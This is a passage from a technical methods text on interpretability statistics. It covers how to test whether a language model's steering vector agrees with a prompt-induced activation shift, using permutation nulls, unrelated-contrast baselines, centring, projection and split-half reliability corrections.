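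This resemblance affected the outcome of Luo and colleagues' main experiment. They added each null vector to the model at a strength that changed its predictions on neutral prompts by a fixed amount, then measured the shift in its preference between two answers. Four of the 320 flipped vectors produced a larger shift than the real steering vector, so the p-value was 5/321, or 0.0156, which missed their preregistered threshold of 0.01. Those four vectors were close to copies of the steering vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 between them and it.

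Luo and colleagues correctly argue that this overlap, which they call alignment leakage, does not break the test. The p-value's validity depends on exchangeability, which the cosines do not affect. The overlap does affect which alternatives the test can distinguish from the null. If the null vectors are near copies of the steering vector, a failed test shows only that the steering vector did not beat those copies. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the distribution of null cosines with the p-value.

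### A lower limit on the overlap

The noise ratio $t$ sets a minimum for $A$. The mean of the squares $(d_i\cdot u)^2$ is at least the square of their mean, and the mean of $d_i\cdot u$ is $\lVert\bar d\rVert$. Therefore

$$A^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\bar d\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2} \;\approx\; \frac{1+t/n}{1+t} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

For the invented steering vector, with $t = 22.2$, the minimum is $\sqrt{1/23.2} \approx 0.21$ at any sample size. The actual value can be much higher, because noise along $u$ also counts towards $A$. Shuffled labels in unpaired data have the same property, because the pooled activations contain the difference between the two groups.

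The minimum rises as the data get cleaner. When $t = 0$, every pair has the same difference, so every flipped vector points exactly along the original or exactly against it (apart from the rare draw that cancels completely). About half the draws then match the observed cosine with the prompt shift, so the p-value is about 0.5 even though the effect is perfectly consistent.

$A$ describes only the cosine between flipped vectors and their original. For the comparison with a prompt shift, the width of the null distribution comes from the same formula with $\hat p/\lVert\hat p\rVert$ in place of $u$. If 5 per cent of the noise variance in the team's pairs lies along the prompt shift, the null standard deviation is about 0.25, and the observed 0.55 is 2.2 standard deviations above zero.

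The cosine is a weak test statistic here because it discards length. In the invented example, a flipped vector is typically a third as long as the real one, which is itself strong evidence that the labels matter. Using the same flips with the projection $\bar d\cdot\hat p/\lVert\hat p\rVert$ instead of the cosine takes length into account. The observed projection lies 6.8 standard deviations from zero, and this figure grows with the number of pairs. With enough pairs, however, even a tiny projection becomes significant, so the cosine is still needed to describe how closely the vectors agree.

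### Subtracting the mean before flipping

Subtracting $\bar d$ from every difference before flipping its sign reduces the overlap. In the invented example, this lowers the null standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.22, so a cosine similarity of 0.55 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero instead of 2.2. The change would be larger with cleaner pairs.

Subtracting the mean also changes the null hypothesis. Flipping the raw differences simulates arbitrary labels, where each difference could equally well have pointed the other way. If the differences are centred first, flipping them simulates a true mean of zero, with the pairs scattered around it as they now scatter around $\bar d$. The centred version is nearly the same as the sampling-noise baseline drawn from the covariance of the pair differences.

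With centred differences the p-value is no longer exact, because $\bar d$ is estimated from the same pairs. The approximation is better with 200 independent pairs than with 10. Some overlap with the steering direction also remains if the concept is stronger in some pairs than in others, because the centred differences still vary along that direction.

Using equal numbers of plus and minus signs has the same effect as centring because the mean cancels. Luo and colleagues used this design in a later experiment, with eight of each sign in every block of 16 pairs, and warned that their overlap figures for independent flips do not apply to it. The exactness proof does not apply either, because the real arrangement (all plus) is not one of the balanced patterns.

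*LLM GerryMandering* fits the separate effect of each value in a persona, flips only the residuals, and then adds the fitted effects back. The resulting null data keep every separate effect and lose only the joint ones. If text length varies across pairs, an analyst of steering vectors could treat it the same way, by fitting the part of each difference that follows length and flipping only the rest. The null hypothesis would then be that the labels have no effect beyond length, and the null cosines need not centre on zero.

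### What a rejection shows

A small p-value shows that activations under the two conditions differ systematically, in a way that overlaps with the other vector. But the two conditions usually differ in more than the intended concept. Suppose the hedged answers in the team's dialogues are longer than the plain ones, and the instruction "Say how sure you are" also prepares the model to write longer answers. Length then contributes to both vectors. Random flips remove the effect of length from the null as thoroughly as they remove the effect of uncertainty, so a cosine of 0.55 could be highly significant even if length accounted for all of it.

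Published data have the same weakness. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used, the desired answer always begins with "No" and the other with "Yes". A vector that only separated those two words would align with the vector from any prompt that made the model contradict people. In the retriever study, the rewritten passages were shorter on average than the human originals in 11 of 12 corpora, by up to 19 per cent. Huang and colleagues made longer rewrites and found that length explained only part of the models' preference for generated text. But they only checked the effect on rankings, so a shared response to length could still contribute to the cosines between mean displacements.

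Rejecting the null does not show that two directions are the same. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) fitted directions for emotional qualities of words in Polish, English and French, and shuffled the word ratings in both languages for each draw from the null. Every comparison gave p < 0.001, but the 95 per cent interval for the cosine between English and Polish was 0.87 to 0.89 for pleasantness and only 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance (the sense of being in control). They interpret a small p-value as a sign that two languages recover the same dimension, but this test can't support that conclusion.

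In another permutation test, Sikora and colleagues pooled the words of two languages, reassigned the language labels at random and refitted both directions. This gives null cosines near 1, so a low observed cosine indicates that the directions differ or, as they acknowledge, that the two word lists have different contents. The test is seldom suitable for comparing a steering vector with a prompt shift, because pooling assumes that the two sets of differences match in length and noise as well as in direction.

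Failure to reject the null is even weaker evidence, since the effect may exist in a form that the test could not detect. For this reason, Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established" when a result fails its scrambled-label control. With flipped pairs, a high $A$ is a specific reason to suspect that the test missed an effect.

To attribute the agreement to uncertainty in particular, the team needs the baseline from unrelated contrasts.

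## Components that all difference vectors share

Two real difference vectors can overlap even when the concepts behind them have nothing in common. Write the prompt shift as $u = c + a$ and the steering vector as $v = c + b$. The parts $a$ and $b$ are specific to each concept, and $c$ is the shared component. If $c$ is orthogonal to $a$ and $b$, and $a$ and $b$ are equally long, then

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{k^2+\gamma}{k^2+1},$$

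where $k$ is the length of $c$ relative to $a$, and $\gamma$ is the cosine between $a$ and $b$. Unrelated concepts have $\gamma = 0$. Their vectors still have a cosine of 0.5 when $c$ is as long as the specific parts, 0.8 when it is twice as long and 0.9 when it is three times as long. At three times the length, even exactly opposite concepts ($\gamma = -1$) produce vectors with a cosine of 0.8.

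It matters where $c$ comes from, because collecting more data removes it in some cases and not in others.

| Source of $c$ | Effect of more data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a reference sample that both vectors subtract | Shrinks $c$ relative to any real effect | Separate reference samples |
| The same questions, templates or speakers | None, unless the new data bring new questions, templates or speakers | Separate inputs |
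| A real direction, such as the effect of having any instruction | None | A matched neutral prompt, then unrelated contrasts |

### Noise in a shared reference

Researchers often subtract one set of control runs from several conditions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common version for data without matched pairs, which subtracts the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples that show a behaviour. The vectors for all behaviours then share a reference.

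Let $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ be the mean activations under two prompts and $\bar h_C$ the mean under a neutral control. Suppose that neither prompt has any effect. All three conditions then have the same true mean, and the sample means differ only by independent errors $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_C$, with expected squared lengths $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$. Each $s$ is the total variance of the activations divided by the number of runs. The dot product of the two difference vectors is

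$$(e_A - e_C)\cdot(e_B - e_C) = e_A\cdot e_B - e_A\cdot e_C - e_C\cdot e_B + \lVert e_C\rVert^2.$$

The first three terms average to zero because the errors are independent, but the last averages $s_C$. Dividing by the typical lengths gives

$$\cos \approx \frac{s_C}{\sqrt{(s_A+s_C)(s_B+s_C)}},$$

which is 1/2 when the three means are equally noisy. Individual cosines scatter around this value, more widely when the effective dimension is low.

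Ten times as much data in all three conditions would leave the cosine at 0.5, because every $s$ shrinks by the same factor. Adding runs only to the control lowers the expected cosine, which falls to 0.2 when the control has four times as many runs as each prompt condition. With a quarter as many, it rises to 0.8.

Real effects reduce the bias, because their squared lengths add to the two brackets in the denominator. Suppose the team in the invented example also ran "Answer formally" on its 50 questions and subtracted the same neutral runs. The noise variance of its prompt shift is 33.3/50, or 0.67 times the squared length of the true shift. If half of that noise comes from the neutral runs, and the two instructions have equally strong but orthogonal effects, the cosine between the two shifts would still be about 0.33/1.67 = 0.20. This bias does not affect the team's observed 0.55, because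 the steering vector comes from separate dialogues.

The bias is negative if the reference enters the two vectors with opposite signs. For $\bar h_A - \bar h_C$ and $\bar h_C - \bar h_B$, noise alone gives an expected cosine of about −0.5. This can happen when someone compares the change in a model's activations from the first stage of a conversation to the second with the change from the second to the third. Noise in the middle stage would make it look as if the later change partly undid the earlier one.

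*Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026) deals with the same bias in measurements of human movement, where a participant's baseline correlates negatively with the change from that baseline. The study pools each participant's measurements from the two conditions, splits them at random into two pseudo-conditions and recomputes the correlation. The average over many splits shows how much correlation the arithmetic produces by itself. Shuffling the condition labels within each question gives an equivalent estimate for activations.

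Avoiding the overlap is simpler. *OCCAM* (2026), which predicts how genetic perturbations change cells, measures an experiment's reproducibility by splitting the treated cells into two halves and giving each half its own control cells. A team comparing two prompts can split its questions the same way, giving each shift its own neutral runs. The smaller samples make both vectors noisier, but independent noise lowers the cosine instead of raising it.

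### The same questions, templates or speakers

Separate control runs are not enough if both vectors come from the same questions. Almost any instruction may shift activations strongly on some questions and barely on others, and two averages over the same 50 questions contain the same mixture. A shared template is harder to deal with, because if every pair in both datasets uses the same sentence frame, changing the topics within it does not remove its effect.

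*Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) shows this with genetic perturbations that should have no effect. Many of the cells are clones, descended from the same ancestor, and a random split puts members of the same clones in both halves. As the number of cells per half rose from 23 to 92, the correlation between the halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24 for one donor, because the larger halves had less sampling noise but kept the features the clones shared. When the two halves contained cells with different guide RNAs (the molecules that target a gene), their shared signal was close to zero at every sample size.

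For activations, the equivalent is to use different questions and templates for the two vectors. Where that is impossible, an analyst can try to estimate the influence of the inputs and subtract it. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) does this for tables of similarities by regressing the similarities between a network's internal representations on the similarities between the inputs. This adjustment assumes that the inputs have a linear, additive influence, an assumption that is unnecessary when the two vectors use separate inputs.

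Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied shared speakers in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli fed recordings of ten people into the model's own output stream, putting the model in the state of producing each recording, and averaged the residual stream over the last few frames. The direction for each emotion was the mean over recordings of that emotion minus the mean over neutral recordings, with 800 clips per emotion.

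Kuli then built each direction from five speakers and compared it with the directions from the other five. At layer 24, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the two groups and 0.60 with surprise. For happiness, the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. A cosine of 0.60 between two emotions was therefore almost as high as the agreement between two estimates of the same emotion, even though it is well below 1. Sadness was clearly separate, as its cosine with itself exceeded its cosine with any other emotion by 0.58.

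The cosines between different emotions were about a third lower with disjoint speakers than when both directions came from all ten. Kuli attributes the whole drop to speaker identity, which is probably too much. Directions built from all ten speakers also subtract the same neutral recordings, so they share the noise in that reference. Halving the number of speakers also makes each direction noisier, which lowers every cosine. A cleaner test would use five speakers throughout, with separate neutral clips for each direction. It would compare the cosine between two emotions when both directions come from the same five people with the cosine when they come from different groups of five.

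### A real common direction

A common direction can also be a real effect of the conditions, in which case it persists even when the vectors are computed from entirely separate data. Adding any instruction lengthens the context and moves the question to later positions. It may also shift the model towards a general state of following instructions, or change the style of its reply. Every prompt shift measured against no prompt will include some of these effects.

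Single-cell biology has a close parallel. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, asked why the average over all perturbed cells, regardless of which gene was targeted, does so well as a trivial prediction of how cells respond to a genetic change. Predictions are usually scored by the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from a control mean. (A correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting each vector's own average entry.) Perturbed cells differ from controls in ways common to most perturbations, so the average predicts much of any particular change.

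To test this explanation, Mejia and colleagues moved the control mean in steps from the average perturbed cell to twice its real distance from that average. The trivial prediction's score rose with the distance, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 in two widely used datasets. The score also fell as the number of control cells grew, as expected if noise in the shared reference contributes to it. But in their simulations, each additional control cell lowered the score less, because a better estimate of the control mean does not bring that mean closer to the perturbed cells.

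For a prompt shift, the first step is to subtract the activations for a neutral prompt with the same number of tokens, rather than those for no prompt, much as Blank and colleagues did with their system prompts. The neutral prompt should also have the same position and form, such as an instruction about something irrelevant. Even a neutral prompt has some content, which affects both shifts if they subtract the same prompt. Averaging over several neutral prompts reduces this problem, and using different ones for the two shifts avoids it.

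Subtracting the activations under a neutral prompt removes only the effects that the neutral prompt also has. If "Say how sure you are" makes replies longer and more careful in tone, and the neutral prompt is an irrelevant instruction that does neither, both effects remain in the prompt shift. Measuring how much these side effects contribute to the cosine similarity requires comparison vectors that also contain them.

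### Comparing with unrelated contrasts

For the unrelated-contrast baseline, the team chooses perhaps ten contrasts that have nothing to do with uncertainty, such as formal against casual or cheerful against flat. It writes 200 pairs for each contrast in the same dialogue format, computes each contrast's difference vector at the same layer and position, and takes that vector's cosine similarity with the prompt shift.

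Suppose these ten cosines have a median of 0.30 and a maximum of 0.42. The median is then 19 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic baseline, even though the contrasts have no connection with uncertainty. A covariance-matched null would widen the baseline but keep it centred on zero, so the team could not learn from it that the typical cosine is 0.30. The observed 0.55 exceeds all ten cosines, which is the evidence for specificity that the team was looking for.

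When none of the ten unrelated contrasts reaches the observed cosine, the rank p-value is $(0+1)/(10+1) = 1/11$, or about 0.09, the smallest value that ten contrasts can give. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 contrasts, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The calculation also assumes that, if the claim were false, the uncertainty contrast would be as likely as any of the others to have the highest cosine. Ten variations on formality would provide little more evidence than one contrast.

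The formula at the start of this section gives a rough idea of the agreement that remains. Taking the median cosine as the size of the shared component, $f = k^2/(k^2+1) = 0.30$, the cosine between the specific parts is

$$\gamma = \frac{\cos(u,v) - f}{1 - f} = \frac{0.55-0.30}{1-0.30} \approx 0.36.$$

This treats $c$ as equally prominent in every vector, which is probably not exactly true, so it should accompany the raw cosines rather than replace them.

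The strictness of the baseline depends on how much data the unrelated contrasts use and which side of each contrast is subtracted. Noisier vectors have lower cosines, so the unrelated contrasts need about as much data as the vector under test. With the same noise ratio but 50 pairs instead of 200, a cosine of 0.30 would fall to about 0.26, and the steering vector would look more specific than it is. Reversing a contrast from "formal minus casual" to "casual minus formal" reverses the sign of the cosine, and neither order is more natural. The team can either fix a rule in advance, such as treating the side with longer replies as positive, or use absolute values throughout.

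The hardest decision is which contrasts count as unrelated. Hedged answers tend to be polite, so a politeness contrast may contain some of the concept under study and make the baseline too strict. A contrast between English and Python code would make it too lenient, since it probably lacks the side effects the baseline is meant to include. The most informative contrasts have the suspected side effects without the concept. It is best to choose them before computing any cosines and to publish the whole list with the individual values.

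If the team instead varies the instruction and holds the steering vector fixed, each instruction should have its own neutral runs. If all ten instructions share one set, noise in that set will shift all ten cosines together.

Existing data sometimes contain a rough version of this check. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compares text vectors with image vectors for eight concepts in the UniAR model. The cosines range from 0.14 to 0.60 for five concepts, including emotion, and are near zero for size, distance and left versus right. A large component common to all text and image vectors would probably have moved those three away from zero too. Pairing each text vector with the seven image vectors for other concepts would also provide an unrelated-contrast baseline without new data.

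### Centring

An analyst might prefer to remove the shared component before computing the cosine. This is usually done by centring, which means subtracting an average, but two different operations are called centring.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, make a good case for subtracting the mean activation from raw activations. They grouped activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, into clusters. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. For DinoV2, a vision model, it went from 0.298 to −0.001. They compare uncentred activations to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

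Centring raw activations does nothing for difference vectors, which have already lost that mean in the subtraction. The other operation takes $K$ difference vectors, averages them, and subtracts that average from each one. This does change the cosines, but it also forces a relationship between them. The centred vectors $\tilde v_1, \ldots, \tilde v_K$ add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Bigl\lVert \sum_k \tilde v_k \Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert\tilde v_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\tilde v_j\cdot\tilde v_k.$$

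Centred vectors sum to zero, so if all $K$ of them have the same length, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$. This is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven, whatever the vectors represent.

In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) proves this centring identity and uses it to withdraw some of the author's own earlier evidence that a model spaces its categories evenly, which was a mean cosine near $-1/(K-1)$ between the averages of word categories. Abrahao now recommends looking at how much the individual cosines vary around their mean. The identity also weakens an inference by Brzozowski and Chung, who take an average cosine near zero as a sign that the centred clusters point evenly in all directions. Any large set of centred vectors with similar lengths would have an average cosine near zero.

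The same problem came up earlier in brain imaging. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulation of brain responses to faces and houses in two runs. The face responses correlated at 0.7 across runs, and every other correlation was 0.3, to represent a pattern common to both conditions. Subtracting the mean of the two conditions within each run made faces and houses perfectly anti-correlated within a run. It also made the two conditions look equally reliable across runs, although only the face responses had a reliable signal of their own. Garrido and colleagues argue that the mean is a poor estimate of the common pattern because it also contains the signals specific to each condition. They advise against subtracting it in most analyses.

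Some choices of reference point implicitly centre the difference vectors. Mejia and colleagues recommend measuring each change from the average perturbed cell instead of the control, which is the same as centring the original difference vectors. Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset has a similar effect if the dataset is split equally among the behaviours. In both cases, a negative cosine may be very weak evidence that two concepts are opposed.

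Centring can also remove useful signal. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether Mistral-7B, a language model, arranges demographic groups in a way that matches real differences in their survey answers. The activations for the 169 groups pointed in nearly the same direction, so centring looked appropriate, and it raised the correlation with the survey from 0.185 to 0.301 when all types of group were pooled. But within each type that Robbani checked, the correlation fell:

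| Groups compared | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Robbani concluded that the pooled gain came from bringing different types of group onto a similar scale, and left the activations uncentred.

These results don't contradict those of Brzozowski and Chung. A large common offset inflates cosines, but removing it can make the measurements less accurate for the comparison of interest. Since both studies centred activations rather than difference vectors, neither establishes whether centring helps when comparing a steering vector with a prompt shift. Centring is easiest to defend for a large, varied set of contrasts, where no single concept contributes much to the average.

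### Projection

Projection removes one chosen direction from both vectors. If $s$ is a unit vector along the common direction, the analyst replaces $v$ with $v - (v\cdot s)s$. For two vectors with cosine $\rho$, whose own cosines with $s$ are $p$ and $q$, the cosine after projection is

$$\frac{\rho - pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}}.$$

In the invented example, suppose the common direction $s$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the prompt shift and 0.5 with the steering vector. Projecting out $s$ then lowers the cosine between the two vectors from 0.55 to 0.36. For an unrelated contrast that also has a cosine of 0.5 with $s$, the cosine with the prompt shift falls from 0.30 to 0. The direction $s$ should come only from the unrelated contrasts, because if the two vectors being compared help define it, projection can push them apart much as centring does.

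Kuli scaled the four emotion directions to length 1 and took $s$ to be their first principal component, computed without subtracting the mean. It accounted for 61 to 64 per cent of their total squared length. At layer 24, anger, happiness and surprise had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with $s$, while the cosine for sadness had a magnitude of only 0.245. Removing $s$ changed the cosine between anger and happiness from +0.69 to −0.56.

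Much of that reversal follows from computing $s$ from the same four vectors. Once $s$ is removed, the remainders must sum to zero when each is weighted by its vector's alignment with $s$. Given the alignments that Kuli reports, this constraint implies an average cosine of roughly −0.4 among the remainders for anger, happiness and surprise. The value of −0.56 is therefore poor evidence that Moshi represents anger and happiness as opposites.

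Kuli also tested the modified vectors by steering with them. Moshi spoke 240 neutral sentences at each setting while Kuli added the anger vector, and an automatic classifier scored the emotion in the resulting speech. Real angry speech scored 0.717 for anger, and unsteered speech scored 0.001.

| Share of the common component kept | Anger score | Happiness score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.334 |
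| Half | 0.288 | 0.162 |
| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.081 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.040 |

The full anger vector made the speech sound more happy than angry. Removing half of the common component corrected this, but removing all of it left almost no anger. Kuli infers that the common component carries part of what makes speech sound angry. Rescaling may also have contributed, since Kuli rescaled every vector to the same length before adding it. Full removal left less than half of the anger vector's length at layer 24, so scaling it back up also magnified any noise in it.

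Two controls make it unlikely that the changes were a general effect of disturbing the model. The sadness vector, which contains little of the common component, steered about equally well at every setting (0.644 to 0.701). Four random directions of the same length barely changed the emotion scores. Keeping half does not work for every emotion, however. The surprise score fell from 0.139 to 0.044 at that setting and did not recover at any other. The study tested one compressed model and used the classifier rather than human listeners to score emotion.

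A linear classifier trained on the same activations still classified anger, happiness and surprise with 68 per cent accuracy at layer 24, against 33 per cent by chance, for speakers not in its training data. Moshi's activations therefore contain information that separates these emotions, even though their mean differences point in nearly the same direction.

The safest main result for the team with the instruction about uncertainty is the original cosine of 0.55, reported beside the ten unrelated ones. The cosine after projection, 0.36, works better as a secondary check because projection may remove part of the concept.

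## Split-half reliability and the highest cosine attainable

Null baselines give the lower reference point for the cosine. The upper reference point depends on how similar each vector would be to a second estimate of the same vector, which the team can measure from data it already has.

### The procedure

Randomly dividing the steering vector's pair differences into two halves and averaging each half gives two estimates of the same vector, $\hat v_A$ and $\hat v_B$. The split-half cosine, $r$, is the cosine between these estimates, averaged over perhaps 1,000 random divisions. The prompt shift has its own split-half cosine, computed the same way by dividing its questions. With unpaired data, each condition should be split separately so that both halves keep the original balance.

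This requires no further runs of the model. Repeating the split keeps the result from depending on a single division, but every split reuses the same pairs, so the spread across splits is not a standard error for $r$.

In the invented example, the split-half cosine is 0.82 for the steering vector, with 100 pairs in each half, and 0.43 for the prompt shift, with 25 questions in each half. The team wants to compare the full vectors, which use 200 pairs and 50 questions and are therefore more reliable than the half-sample vectors.

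### From half the data to all of it

Write an estimate from $n$ pairs as $\hat v = \mu + e$, where $\mu$ is the true vector and $e$ is the sampling error. By the definition of the noise ratio $t$, the expected squared length of $e$ is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2\, t/n$. Now imagine a second estimate from $n$ fresh pairs, with its own independent error. The errors average to zero, so the expected dot product of the two estimates is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Each has an expected squared length of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2(1+t/n)$. Dividing one by the other gives the reliability:

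$$R \approx \frac{1}{1+t/n}.$$

Each half of the data contains only $n/2$ pairs, which doubles the noise term:

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1+2t/n}.$$

Solving the second equation for $t/n$ gives $(1-r)/(2r)$, and substituting this into the first gives

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves. Varshney traces the underlying argument to Charles Spearman's papers of 1904 and 1910 and William Brown's paper of 1910. In the invented example, the formula raises 0.82 to 0.90 for the steering vector and 0.43 to 0.60 for the prompt shift.

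With weak vectors, the result depends on whether one averages the cosines before or after applying the formula. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a common version in neuroscience, which applies the formula to each split, averages the results and replaces a negative average with zero. But the formula enlarges negative values more than positive ones. Two splits with cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 become 0.46 and −0.86, which average −0.20, whereas averaging the cosines first gives 0. Averaging first is safer when some splits have cosines below zero.

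If new data are easy to obtain, the team can avoid the formula by repeating the whole procedure on fresh samples of the full size. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, does this with four random seeds per model and averages the agreement over the six pairs of repetitions.

### The ceiling and the corrected cosine

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the true steering vector and the true prompt shift, with reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the errors in the two estimates are independent of each other, the expected dot product of the estimates is $\mu_1\cdot\mu_2$. Noise makes their typical lengths $\lVert\mu_1\rVert/\sqrt{R_1}$ and $\lVert\mu_2\rVert/\sqrt{R_2}$. The expected cosine is therefore

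$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat v,\hat p)] \approx \cos(\mu_1,\mu_2)\,\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

If the true directions are identical, the first factor is 1 and the expected cosine is $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, the reliability ceiling. Dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling gives the corrected cosine, an estimate of the cosine between the true directions:

$$\widehat{\cos}(\mu_1,\mu_2) = \frac{\cos(\hat v,\hat p)}{\sqrt{R_1R_2}}.$$

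| Invented data | Steering vector | Prompt shift |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half cosine $r$ | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reliability $R$ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The corrected cosine is 0.55/0.73, or about 0.75. By this estimate, the true directions are about 41 degrees apart, compared with 57 degrees for the estimated vectors. The team would need a confidence interval to tell whether the true cosine could be 1.

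The ceiling is an expected value, so an individual cosine can exceed it by chance. The ceiling can also be higher than the reliability of the noisier vector, as it is here (0.73 against 0.60). The 0.60 is the cosine expected between the prompt shift and an equally noisy repeat of it. The steering vector is much less noisy, so if the two directions were identical, their cosine should have been about 0.73. Comparing the observed 0.55 with 0.60 therefore overstates how well the directions match.

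*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that, for differences in answers by ideology, two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation of only 0.35 with each other, while a language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with a half. The predictions have no sampling noise, so the limit for a perfect prediction is $\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 0.59. Similarly, if a steering vector is computed from so many pairs that its reliability $R_1$ is practically 1, the ceiling on its cosine with a prompt shift is $\sqrt{R_2}$.

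### Varshney's formula and measurements

Varshney derives the half-sample value for unpaired data with $n$ prompts in each class. The activations have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in all $d$ dimensions, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class means divided by $\sigma$. The expected split-half cosine is then

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

This is the formula for $r$ given above, written in different symbols. A difference of two class means has noise variance $2d\sigma^2/n$, so $t = 2d/\rho^2$ and $4/\kappa = 2t/n$. The full-sample reliability is $1/(1+2/\kappa)$.

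The derivation approximates the average cosine by a ratio of two averages, so Varshney checked it by simulation. Across eleven settings with $\kappa$ from 0.77 to 627, the largest error was 0.0015. Settings with the same $\kappa$ should give the same result according to the formula, and they nearly did. In 4,096 dimensions, 512 prompts per class with $\rho = 10$ gave 0.7579, and 2,048 with $\rho = 5$ gave 0.7577.

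Individual cosines can still be far from the average. In 64 dimensions with $\kappa = 0.77$, the simulated cosines had a mean of 0.159 and a standard deviation of 0.122. In 4096 dimensions with $\kappa = 1.12$, the standard deviation was only 0.014. The simulated noise was equally strong in every direction, so its effective dimension was $d$. Real activations with a low effective dimension should behave more like the 64-dimensional case, so a reliability estimated from one small dataset of such activations may be quite inaccurate.

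On real activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, the measured split-half cosines ranged from 0.979 to 0.994 across six layers, and the formula predicted them to within 0.0008 at every layer. As Varshney points out, this agreement does not show that the noise was equal in all directions, because the formula depends only on the noise's total variance.

Varshney describes these values as the agreement between two independent runs, but they come from halves of 128 prompts per class. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two runs with 256 prompts per class would agree at 0.989 to 0.997. The difference is negligible here, but for the invented prompt shift the same correction raises the value from 0.43 to 0.60.

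Varshney calls the split-half value a "floor" when testing whether a vector survives quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. Sampling error alone would lower the cosine between two estimates of an unchanged vector to this value, so Varshney argues that only a clearly higher cosine is evidence of preservation. The cosine can be higher because both vectors come from the same prompts and share much of their sampling error. For vectors with independent errors, the same value is a ceiling.

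These measurements come from one preprint, one small model and an easy contrast. The measured $\rho$ was between 33 and 61, giving a noise ratio $t$ of 0.8 to 2.8, compared with 22.2 for the invented steering vector. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so any difference in topic or format between the collections counts as signal. A difference vector for a subtler contrast in matched pairs could be far less reliable with the same number of prompts.

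A mistake in Varshney's pilot shows how hard it is to guess the reliability. Some of the harmless prompts asked the model to work on a passage that was missing. Varshney expected these prompts to add noise and reduce $\rho$ at every layer. But after the prompts were fixed, $\rho$ fell from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 and rose from 52.5 to 56.1 at layer 24. The fall at layer 4 corresponds to an increase of about 40 per cent in the noise ratio.

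### What to split

A split-half cosine counts whatever differs between the halves as error and whatever they share as part of the true vector. The choice of what to split therefore determines which vector's reliability is measured.

| Unit kept whole within a half | Question the reliability answers |
|---|---|
| Single pairs or questions | Would more items of the same kind give the same vector? |
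| Topics or scenarios | Would new topics give it? |
| Templates | Would a different sentence frame give it? |
| Paraphrases of the instruction | Would the same request in other words give it? |
| Speakers or writers | Would other people's material give it? |

If the team's 200 pairs are 10 scenarios with 20 paraphrases each, as before, a random split divides each scenario's paraphrases between the halves. The scenarios' quirks then raise the agreement between the halves as if they were part of the concept.

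Suppose the averaged scenario quirks have a quarter of the squared length of the true vector, and the noise from individual pairs has 0.139 of it. A random split counts only the pair noise as error, so the half-sample cosine is about $1.25/(1.25+0.278) = 0.82$ and the reliability is 0.90. If each scenario stays whole within one half, both sources count as error, and the half-sample cosine falls to $1/(1+0.5+0.278) = 0.56$ and the reliability to 0.72.

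Keeping scenarios whole lowers the ceiling from 0.73 to 0.66 and raises the corrected cosine from 0.75 to 0.84. Randomly splitting related items therefore makes the ceiling too high, so part of the sampling error looks like a real difference between the two directions. Kuli's comparison of emotion directions across disjoint groups of speakers avoids this problem for voices.

The random split would still be correct if the claim were only about those ten scenarios. To support a claim about expressing uncertainty in general, the team should keep each scenario entirely in one half and use the number of scenarios as $n$ in the formulas.

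All 50 questions used for the prompt shift have the same instruction, so splitting the questions can't show whether "Say how sure you are" and "State your confidence" would shift the activations in the same direction. The team would need to test several wordings to find out.

Liu and colleagues used a split-half ceiling in their study of medical errors. They told four models how many times worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm, or the reverse. For each type of error, they took the mean activation when that error was described as 20 times as bad as the other and subtracted the mean when it was described as 2 times as bad. The two types of error call for opposite changes in the decision, so if a model takes this into account, its two vectors should point in different directions, perhaps even opposite ones. A cosine near the ceiling would suggest that the activations follow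 the size of the number regardless of which error it refers to.

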